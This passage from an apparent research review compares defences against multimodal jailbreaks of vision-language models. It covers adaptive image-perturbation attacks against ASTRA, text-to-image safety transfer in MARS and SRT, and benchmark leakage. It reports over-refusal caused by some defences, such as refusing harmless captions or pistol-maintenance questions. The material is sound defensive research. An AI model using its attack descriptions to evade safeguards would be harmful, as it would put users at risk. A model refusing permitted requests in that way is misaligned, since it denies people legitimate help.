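In these tests, prompt-level defences do show the weakness predicted in the argument for steering. JailGuard stopped most CS-DJ attacks and almost no MML attacks, while QGuard did the reverse. AdaShield's static prompt helped against all four attacks, but more than a third of MML attacks still succeeded.

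However, the benchmark has no results for activation steering, which might be just as uneven. Outsiders can't access GPT-4o's internals to steer it, so Jia and colleagues tested two defences that need such access, CoCa and safety fine-tuning, on LLaVA-1.5 instead. Two of the four attacks almost never worked on that model even without a defence, so their results show little about how much the defences help.

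Liu, Kim and colleagues also tested unfamiliar attacks, using multi-turn dialogues against five defences designed for single requests. A safety prompt called DPP did best, slightly ahead of AdaShield-A. DPP raised the safety score (out of 5) from 2.42 to 3.74 in escalation dialogues, with almost no loss of helpfulness, and from 2.87 to 4.05 in context-switch dialogues, with a small gain in helpfulness.

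Immune, which uses a reward model to guide the choice of each token, raised the second safety score to 3.53 but reduced helpfulness from 3.65 to 2.77. Immune doesn't steer activations, so this result doesn't show how well representation-level defences work. But a written instruction can evidently help in a setting its developers didn't design it for. Testing a steering method on the same dialogues would allow a useful comparison.

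### Attackers who know the defence

Unlike an unfamiliar attack, which gets past a defence by chance, an adaptive attack is designed to get past it. Wang, Wang and Zhang gave the attacker the model's parameters, the steering vector, its strength and the calibration point $h_0$. They then used PGD to make 30 new images against the steered model.

Each cell gives the ASR in percent for the undefended model, for ASTRA against ordinary attack images, and for ASTRA against the adaptive images.

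| Perturbation limit | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 44.55 / 9.09 / 13.64 | 67.27 / 6.06 / 58.16 | 51.82 / 4.55 / 30.00 |
| 32/255 | 47.27 / 13.18 / 13.64 | 70.46 / 5.00 / 60.00 | 56.36 / 10.91 / 34.55 |
| 64/255 | 49.09 / 15.46 / 24.55 | 71.82 / 18.18 / 59.09 | 55.45 / 13.64 / 32.73 |
| None | 53.64 / 9.09 / 22.73 | 76.36 / 15.45 / 69.09 | 53.64 / 12.43 / 32.73 |

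One way to summarise this is to calculate how much of the original protection survives:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{undefended}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{adaptive}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{undefended}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{ordinary}}}$$

Under attack, MiniGPT-4 kept 69% to 99% of ASTRA's protection, LLaVA about half, and Qwen2-VL only 12% to 24%. Wang, Wang and Zhang conclude that ASTRA still gives robust protection in most cases, which is fair for MiniGPT-4 but not for Qwen2-VL.

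Qwen2-VL kept more protection against abusive text. Its toxicity score under adaptive attack was between 9% and 25%, compared with 50% to 56% without the defence. Even on the same model, a defence can therefore resist an attacker with one goal but fail against an attacker with another.

These figures are also minimum estimates of how often an attacker could succeed. Wang, Wang and Zhang reused each adaptive image for many requests. An attacker who optimised a separate image for each request, or ran the search several times and kept the best result, might succeed more often.

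Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the steering off, so they don't need an adaptive image. Adaptive images matter when a company offers a steered version of an open model, because the attacker knows the original weights but can't remove the defence. The company can keep its steering vector secret, so the attacker may not have complete knowledge, although they could try to approximate the vector by following the published method.

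Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test of NullSteer. At a limit of 64/255, the adaptive ASR was 19.3%, compared with 49.1% for the undefended model and 24.55% for ASTRA. But they tested only MiniGPT-4, the model on which ASTRA had held up best, so their experiment doesn't show whether NullSteer would also lose most of its protection on Qwen2-VL. The adaptive test of JRS-Rem likewise used one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

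A comparable test of a safety prompt would optimise images with the prompt in place, using the same photographs and number of steps. For JailGuard or ECSO, the attack would also have to account for the altered copies or the self-check. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) reports a strong new attack on GPT-4o with AdaShield and other defences in place, but the attack was not adapted to each defence. Such results can't show whether a safety prompt would lose more or less of its protection than ASTRA did.

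### Old models and newer ones

All of ASTRA's results come from MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, both from 2023, and Qwen2-VL, from 2024. NullSteer's paper appeared in 2026 but used the same three models.

Researchers have tested several prompt-level defences on newer models, including in the multi-turn tests on Qwen3-VL-8B. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that AdaShield cut FigStep's ASR on Qwen3-VL-2B from 28.0% to 15.0%, while the model's utility score fell from 59.2 to 57.9. The paper's own defence cut the ASR to 10.5%, with a utility score of 58.9.

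Steering defences have also had some testing on newer models. In *STEERPROBE*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested three of them, including NullSteer, on three models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. They found that rewording or altering the same requests raised the average harmful rate from 7.43% to 18.36%. D'Incà and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their steering method, MARS, which raised refusals of neutrally reworded HADES requests on all five models they tested, in one case from 17.2% to 92.0%.

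Newer models are not uniformly harder to attack. Jia and colleagues tested models without added defences and found that FigStep succeeded 4.20% of the time on GPT-5 and 30.93% on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. MML's success rate was 15.27% on GPT-5 and 50.67% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those models are no longer current, and a defence's value on their successors will depend on which attacks still work.

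Experiments must be much larger when few attacks succeed. Researchers would need roughly 1,500 independent requests for each defence to distinguish an ASR of 5% from one of 3%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. ASTRA's test set of 110 was large enough to show a clear gap on MiniGPT-4, where more than half of the attacks worked, but it would be far too small for a model that already refuses 95% of them.

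## Transfer of safety between text and images

Harmful text is much easier to collect than harmful combinations of image and text, so developers would like defences built from text to work on images too (text-to-image transfer). In image-to-text transfer, a defence built from attack images also stops text-only attacks. Either kind of defence may also have to handle requests like the one with the rooftop photograph, where only the combination of image and text is harmful.

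### ASTRA's text vectors and image vectors

ASTRA's steering vector comes from perturbed images. Wang, Wang and Zhang compared it with two vectors from text, one based on refusals and the other on jailbreak templates. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent against perturbed images, averaged over the four perturbation limits.

| Steering vector | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
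|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 71.5 | 54.3 |
| Text, jailbreak templates | 38.2 | 69.1 | 22.5 |
| Text, refusals | 19.1 | 33.9 | 22.0 |
| Images (ASTRA) | 11.7 | 11.2 | 10.4 |

The template vector had almost no effect on Qwen2-VL. In the separate test of abusive text, it raised that model's average toxicity score from 52.8% to 66.4%. Wang, Wang and Zhang conclude that textual and visual jailbreaks get past a model's refusals by different mechanisms. Some text-to-image transfer still occurred, but it depended heavily on which text the vector came from. The template vector more than halved the ASR on LLaVA, and the refusal vector more than halved it on all three models.

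ASTRA's lead over the refusal vector may also come partly from $h_0$, the central point from which it measures each activation. When Wang, Wang and Zhang left out $h_0$ on Qwen2-VL, ASTRA's image vector had an average ASR of 49.8%, worse than the 33.9% for the refusal vector derived from text.

The test of image-to-text transfer used GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a request. The steering vector came from images perturbed by at most 16/255, without any text jailbreaks. On 55 requests, steering reduced the attack success rate from 58.18% to 9.09% on MiniGPT-4, from 81.82% to 30.91% on Qwen2-VL and from 92.73% to 14.55% on LLaVA.

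GCG is a favourable test, though, because it resembles the attack that produced the vector. Both use gradients to search for an input that makes a harmful answer more likely, although GCG changes characters and the other attack changes pixels. On Qwen2-VL, the same vector barely helped against harmful requests written inside images. Transfer may therefore depend more on how an attack works than on whether it uses text or images. Persuasive writing or role-play would have been a useful test of this, but GCG was the only text attack in the experiment.

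### How MARS applies a text direction to images

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that refusals of toxic text do not carry over to toxic images by default. It attributes this to poor alignment between image and text activations, and proposes a training method that aligns them.

D'Incà and colleagues found a correction that needs no training. They first computed refusal directions from 100 harmful and 100 harmless text instructions, then steered three VLMs along them while the models captioned safe and unsafe images. At most layers, the steered models refused more of the unsafe images than the safe ones, so the text directions carried over to images to some extent. But at layer 10 of Gemma 3, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe images.

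The trouble was an offset. Adding an image, whatever it showed, tended to move the last token's activation towards refusal, and this common movement hid the smaller difference between safe and unsafe images. MARS, the method D'Incà and colleagues published in June 2026, estimates the offset and removes it before deciding whether to steer:

1. Compute the unit refusal direction $\hat{d}$ from text alone, along with the mean activations of accepted and refused requests, $\mu_{\mathrm{acc}}$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$.
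2. Give the model 128 randomly coloured images, which have visual structure but no meaning, and average their activations to get $\mu_{\mathrm{neu}}$. Subtract this from each new activation, so that $h_c = h - \mu_{\mathrm{neu}}$.
3. Keep only a positive component along the refusal direction, $s = \max(h_c \cdot \hat{d},\, 0)\,\hat{d}$. If the component is negative, leave the activation alone.
4. Find the distance $r$ from $h_c$ to the nearer of the two means (also centred), and steer by that distance:

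$$h' = h + \frac{r}{\lVert s \rVert + \epsilon}\,s$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. MARS makes this change at one layer, for all the prompt's tokens and the answer's first token.

D'Incà and colleagues use three scores that need only text to choose the layer. The scores measure how closely the refusal direction matches one computed from a second set of requests, how well the two means classify those new requests, and how far the safe requests among them lie on the accepting side. They rescale each score from 0 to 1 across the layers, then pick the layer with the highest total. The chosen layer was between 22 and 26 for all five models they tested.

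Dividing by $\lVert s \rVert$ in step 4 cancels the size of $s$, so any push is about $r$ long, however weakly the input points towards refusal. Suppose $\hat{d} = (1,0)$ and the means are at $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$. An activation at $h_c = (0.1, 3)$ is 3.55 from the nearer mean, so it moves to $(3.65, 3)$, but an almost identical activation at $(-0.1, 3)$ does not move.

The gate in step 3 is therefore the only protection for harmless inputs, and it works only if the centring is accurate. The ablation confirms this. The table gives refusal rates on ViSU, a set of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images that the models had to caption. Each cell shows the percentage of safe images refused, then the percentage of unsafe images refused.

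| Model | No defence | ECSO | MARS | MARS without centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 0.1 / 17.7 | 1.3 / 43.3 | 4.0 / 26.4 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 37.0 | 7.3 / 68.1 | 99.2 / 97.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 0.5 / 16.1 | 10.3 / 70.4 | 63.9 / 72.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 0.1 / 14.8 | 2.2 / 78.5 | 14.8 / 97.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 0.1 / 22.9 | 0.6 / 51.1 | 5.3 / 66.4 |

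Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images without centring and 7.3% with it. Centring with eight coloured images worked nearly as well as with 128.

*Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that steering text activations late in the prompt can outweigh the image's influence, so that the model fails to refuse when only the image gives it reason to. Its method adds a training term that keeps the learned shift close to one derived from images. MARS seems to avoid the worst of this problem on ViSU. The images there differ in safety while the task stays the same, so the gap between MARS's two refusal rates must come from the images.

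Captioning is an odd test of safety, however. A blind user or a content moderator may need a description of a violent photograph, and a model is not clearly safer if a defence makes it refuse to give one.

### Instructions, videos and ordinary questions

HADES is a more natural test because the user asks for instructions. D'Incà and colleagues replaced its openly harmful requests with a neutral question about how to perform the activity in the image. They also tested unsafe videos with benign-looking prompts from the Video-SafetyBench benchmark. MMMU measures ordinary ability. Each cell gives the result with no defence, with ECSO and with MARS.

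| Model | HADES, refused (%) | Videos, refused (%) | MMMU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.9 / 17.9 / 59.2 | – | 39.8 / 39.8 / 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 17.2 / 73.2 / 95.8 | 28.8 / 47.2 / 69.2 | 50.1 / 50.1 / 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 16.7 / 16.8 / 88.3 | 4.7 / 9.0 / 11.9 | 51.3 / 51.3 / 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 62.0 / 67.2 / 98.3 | 28.8 / 32.0 / 88.2 | 50.8 / 50.8 / 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 65.3 / 66.1 / 99.5 | 26.2 / 34.9 / 78.2 | 50.8 / 50.8 / 38.2 |

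(For Molmo2, the paper also gives 92.0% on HADES and 67.8% on videos with MARS.)

ECSO, which has the model check its own answer and then replaces the image with a caption, helped a lot only on Molmo2. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit on other models to the self-check, which is done without the image and so can miss harm that only the image reveals.

The refusal rates come from a search for stock phrases, which overstates MARS's performance on at least one model. InternVL 3.5 was counted as refusing 88.3% of the HADES requests, but Llama Guard judged only 79.8% of its answers safe. At least 8.5% of the answers must therefore have contained a refusal phrase but been judged unsafe by Llama Guard.

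The video results are impressive given that MARS uses no video. When a user asked how to reproduce the condition of a distressed bird in a clip, Molmo2 explained how to bind the bird with wire. With MARS, it refused and recommended a vet. But transfer largely failed on InternVL 3.5, which still answered about 88% of the video requests. SASA, a defence that trains a classifier on activations using image-and-text data, raised that model's refusals to 76.9%, so the activations evidently contained a usable signal that the text direction did not capture. The video results include no harmless videos, so over-refusal on video is unknown.

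MARS left MMMU accuracy almost unchanged on four models, but Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its score. On the harder MMMU-Pro, that model's accuracy fell from 35.6% to 24.5%. D'Incà and colleagues call this "modest over-refusal", which understates the drop. The ViSU results did not indicate this problem, since Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of the safe images there. Centring does not explain the drop, because leaving it out produced nearly the same MMMU-Pro score, 25.8%.

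No single way of using text directions worked best on every model. AdaSteer, an earlier steering method built from text, looks like the better choice for Qwen3.5, where it raised refusals to 92.4% on HADES and 67.8% on the videos, with MMMU accuracy at 52.0%. But on Gemma 3, it lowered HADES refusals from 17.9% to 11.4%.

### How ASTRA's and MARS's results can both hold

A text-derived vector failed against images in ASTRA's tests and a text-derived direction succeeded in MARS's, but the harmful content was in different parts of the input. ASTRA's tests pair an openly harmful typed request with an image perturbed to suppress the refusal, while MARS's pair a neutral prompt with a harmful picture. An attacker who optimises pixels can push activations in whatever direction makes the model comply, including directions that written jailbreaks never use, whereas an ordinary photograph of violence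 has not been optimised to do this.

D'Incà and colleagues did not test MARS against perturbation attacks, and Wang, Wang and Zhang did not test their text vectors on harmful pictures. The closest match between the papers is the refusal vector tested in ASTRA, which resembles the direction in MARS and did transfer. The papers therefore disagree mostly about jailbreak templates, and mostly about Qwen2-VL.

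The choice of layer could explain some of the remaining difference. Wang, Wang and Zhang used one fixed layer for each model size, while MARS picks a layer for each model. When D'Incà and colleagues removed the score for classifying new requests, the method picked a different layer on Molmo2, and refusals of unsafe images fell from 68.1% to 12.3%. A text direction that appears useless at one layer can work well at another. Centring has a similarly large effect in both papers.

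The models differ too, and newer ones may have stronger text refusals to transfer. This can't be the whole explanation, because MARS also worked to some extent on LLaVA-1.5-13B, which refused only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions. D'Incà and colleagues had to compute the direction from those 33 refusals, but MARS still raised the model's refusal rate by 32.1 percentage points on HADES and 28.1 on ViSU.

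A direct test would compare a vector built from text refusals with one built from perturbed images, using the same centring and layer selection for both. Each vector would be tested against perturbation attacks and harmful images. If the text vector failed only against perturbations, the type of attack would be the most likely explanation.

### When the text gives the harm away

Transfer of safety from text to images can look better than it is if the benchmark's text already reveals the harm. For example, if a picture of a gambling site comes with a typed request about an online gambling site, a model can refuse without using the picture. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, call this visual safety information leakage. They started from the puzzling earlier finding that safety training on text alone protected VLMs about as well as training on images and text.

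They measured leakage with a safety classifier $J$. An unsafe pair of text $T$ and image $I$ leaks if

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

They applied this test to four benchmarks. On VLSafe, the classifier judged 91.35% of the pairs unsafe, and 91.08% were also unsafe on the text alone. The gap was below one percentage point on all four benchmarks. One of them was a version of FigStep's question set in which the typed query repeats the request in the image. FigStep attacks with an innocuous typed prompt do not leak the request through the text.

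The neutral rewording of HADES shows how much such leakage can affect a result. In D'Incà and colleagues' experiments, the five undefended models refused between 76.6% and 96.5% of the original harmful requests, but only between 16.7% and 65.3% when the same images came with the neutral prompt. A developer who tested only the original version would have concluded that these models hardly needed a defence.

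Hu and colleagues built VLSBench so that the text of a query would not reveal the danger in its image. They had language models and VLMs write harmful queries about images, then had GPT-4o reword each one to hide the danger. They filtered the results with GPT-4o and by hand, leaving 2,241 image-text pairs. In one pair, the image shows drugs and syringes and the text asks about getting fast results with "this equipment".

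The table compares fine-tuning on text alone with fine-tuning on images and text. Each cell gives the percentage of safe answers, first on VLSafe, which leaks, and then on VLSBench, which doesn't.

| Model | No safety training | Text only | Images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.32 / 6.60 | 99.64 / 13.99 | 95.95 / 21.26 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.00 / 8.65 | 99.91 / 14.71 | 98.02 / 28.03 |
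| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77.48 / 13.77 | 99.91 / 67.42 | 99.19 / 78.39 |

Text-only training appears to solve the problem completely on VLSafe but barely helps the LLaVA models on VLSBench. Hu and colleagues emphasise that training on both images and text did better, which is true for all three models. But the Qwen2-VL results are also good evidence for transfer, since text-only training raised the model's safe answers by almost 54 points and adding images raised them by only 11 more. Most of those safe answers were warnings, which the benchmark counts as safe, rather than refusals.

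A safety prompt also did surprisingly well, raising LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe answers from 6.6% to 44.5% in a test on 500 of the VLSBench pairs. None of the six training methods that Hu and colleagues tried on this model exceeded 35.47% on the full benchmark. A text instruction can evidently make a model respond to danger in an image, even if the model learned little about visual harm from text examples.

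### SRT and harm that depends on the image

Like MARS, SRT is based on the observation that VLMs already refuse harmful text. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the harmful cues were in the text, but only 53.3% when they were in the image.

They read through 200 failures, half from VLSBench and half from SIUO, the benchmark that includes the rooftop photograph. In 37% of cases, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous part of the image. In the other 63%, it noticed the relevant object but missed what the object implied. For example, when asked for tips on swapping the components of "this mechanical item", it correctly identified the item as a pistol and then gave the tips.

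Xiao and colleagues also measured attention in the layers most closely tied to refusal. Harmful words in openly harmful text received 16.23% of the attention to text tokens, but when the danger was in an image, the tokens representing it received only 2.98% of the attention to image tokens. They take this as a sign that the model gives too little attention to visual danger.

The two percentages have different bases, however. With even attention, one harmful word in a ten-word question would receive 10%, while a gun covering 8 of 256 image tokens would receive about 3%. The comparison alone therefore can't show that dangerous image tokens are neglected. In a more informative later measurement, steering with SRT increased attention to these tokens, although this doesn't prove that the extra attention caused the safer answers.

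SRT's starting vector is a difference in means between two harmful groups:

$$v_0 = \mu_{\mathrm{text}} - \mu_{\mathrm{failed}}$$

The first mean comes from openly harmful text that the model refused, and the second from harmful combinations of image and text that it answered. Because both groups are harmful, $v_0$ should depend less on the difference between harmful and harmless content than the standard refusal direction does.

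Many such vectors make the model refuse everything, so Xiao and colleagues add each candidate to the activations and measure how much it raises the log-odds that the answer begins with a refusal. They keep the candidate whose increase for harmful pairs most exceeds its increase for harmless questions. The best layers were 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 15 in Gemma-3-12B, just before the layers where steering has its strongest effect on refusal.

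They then refine the vector $v$ by gradient descent while the model stays frozen, with the loss

$$L = \lambda_1 \mathbb{E}_{C}\bigl[E(v_0) - E(v)\bigr]_+ + \lambda_2 \mathbb{E}_{B}\bigl[E(v)\bigr] + \lambda_3 \mathbb{E}_{C}\bigl[R(v_0) - R(v)\bigr]_+ + \lambda_4 \mathbb{E}_{B}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, P_v)\bigr]$$

Here $C$ is the set of harmful pairs and $B$ is the set of harmless questions. $E(v)$ is the relative change that $v$ causes in a later layer's activations, $R(v)$ is the log-odds of refusal, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The terms in $C$ penalise $v$ if it affects harmful pairs less than $v_0$ did. The terms in $B$ penalise any effect on harmless questions, including changes in the model's output probabilities from $P$ to $P_v$.

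The same finished vector is applied at a fixed strength to every input, so any selectivity has to come from its direction. MARS and ASTRA instead adjust the steering strength for each input.

SRT uses images as well as text. Its harmful set is 300 samples from VLSBench, and its harmless set is all 217 samples it takes from MM-Vet. Its scores on those two benchmarks are therefore not independent tests of the method.

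Xiao and colleagues compared SRT with four earlier defences. CoCA adjusts the model's output scores using a safety instruction, and ShiftDC removes the part of an image's effect that makes a request look safe. ETA evaluates the image and the answer, then guides generation towards a safer response. DTR reduces the influence of image tokens that shift the model away from safety. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that were unsafe.

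| Defence | SIUO | HoliSafe SSU | VLSBench | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | HoliSafe, harmful text and safe image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.70 | 56.68 | 34.09 | 43.10 | 28.6 | 33.25 |
| ETA | 44.91 | 50.41 | 29.06 | 33.80 | 9.8 | 33.03 |
| DTR | 44.31 | 56.68 | 23.59 | 41.42 | 15.4 | 33.81 |
| ShiftDC | 42.51 | 86.49 | 35.10 | 47.73 | 22.8 | 42.15 |
| CoCA | 41.91 | 56.26 | 39.93 | 38.39 | 10.2 | 37.37 |
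| SRT | 19.76 | 19.35 | 1.47 | 23.10 | 8.2 | 8.00 |

SIUO and HoliSafe's SSU cases are the best test of combined harm, because the image and the text are each safe on their own. The four earlier defences reduced unsafe answers on SIUO by less than five percentage points, while SRT more than halved them. SRT's advantage was much smaller on FigStep, where ETA and CoCA also did well. For the three other models in the main comparison, SRT also had the lowest rate of unsafe answers on every safety test, although InternVL2-8B with SRT still gave unsafe answers to 41.31% of the SIUO requests.

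On Qwen3-VL, ShiftDC raised the unsafe rate on HoliSafe's SSU cases from 56.68% to 86.49%. On the other three models, it changed the rate by less than two points. The increase on Qwen3-VL makes some sense, because ShiftDC moves the activation to where a caption would have put it, and a caption of a safe image gives the model no reason to refuse. But part of the increase may come from the scoring. The HoliSafe answers here were scored by searching for refusal phrases, so a helpful answer with a clear warning counts as unsafe. On SIUO, where GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, ShiftDC slightly reduced the unsafe rate.

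The 1.47% on VLSBench is the least trustworthy figure in SRT's row because VLSBench overlaps with SRT's training data. Xiao and colleagues ran a better test by building the vector from SIUO instead. The unsafe rate on VLSBench was then 3.16%, still far below the undefended model's 34.09%. So the vector seems to transfer between images that are dangerous in themselves and combinations of parts that are each safe alone.

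Most of the safety gain on Qwen3-VL came from the averaged vector $v_0$, before any refinement. On SIUO, $v_0$ alone cut the unsafe rate to 25.14%, and refinement lowered it further to 19.76%. On Gemma-3-12B, refinement made the model less safe but more useful, raising the unsafe rate from 11.37% to 23.35% and the MM-Vet score from 56.0 to 62.3.

Lee and colleagues give independent evidence that, inside VLMs, refusals of text and images that are harmful in combination are linked to refusals of openly harmful text. This link would help explain why SRT, which trains on harmful combinations, also reduced the rate of unsafe answers to harmful text paired with a safe image from 33.25% to 8.00%.

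SRT's effect on harmless requests is less clear. Qwen3-VL's scores on MME and on a set of open questions about images barely changed. The share of its SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.18% to 69.88%, so the model wasn't just refusing everything. But every SIUO request is hazardous, and the other tests contain few borderline questions. With SRT, the model refused to discuss changing a pistol's parts even for maintenance, which a licensed owner might reasonably ask about.

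HoliSafe could have provided a sharper test, because it also contains pairs in which the image and text are harmless both separately and together. Xiao and colleagues report results only for its four harmful combinations. Refusal rates on the harmless pairs would help show whether SRT makes the model recognise dangerous combinations or just makes it more likely to refuse anything unusual.
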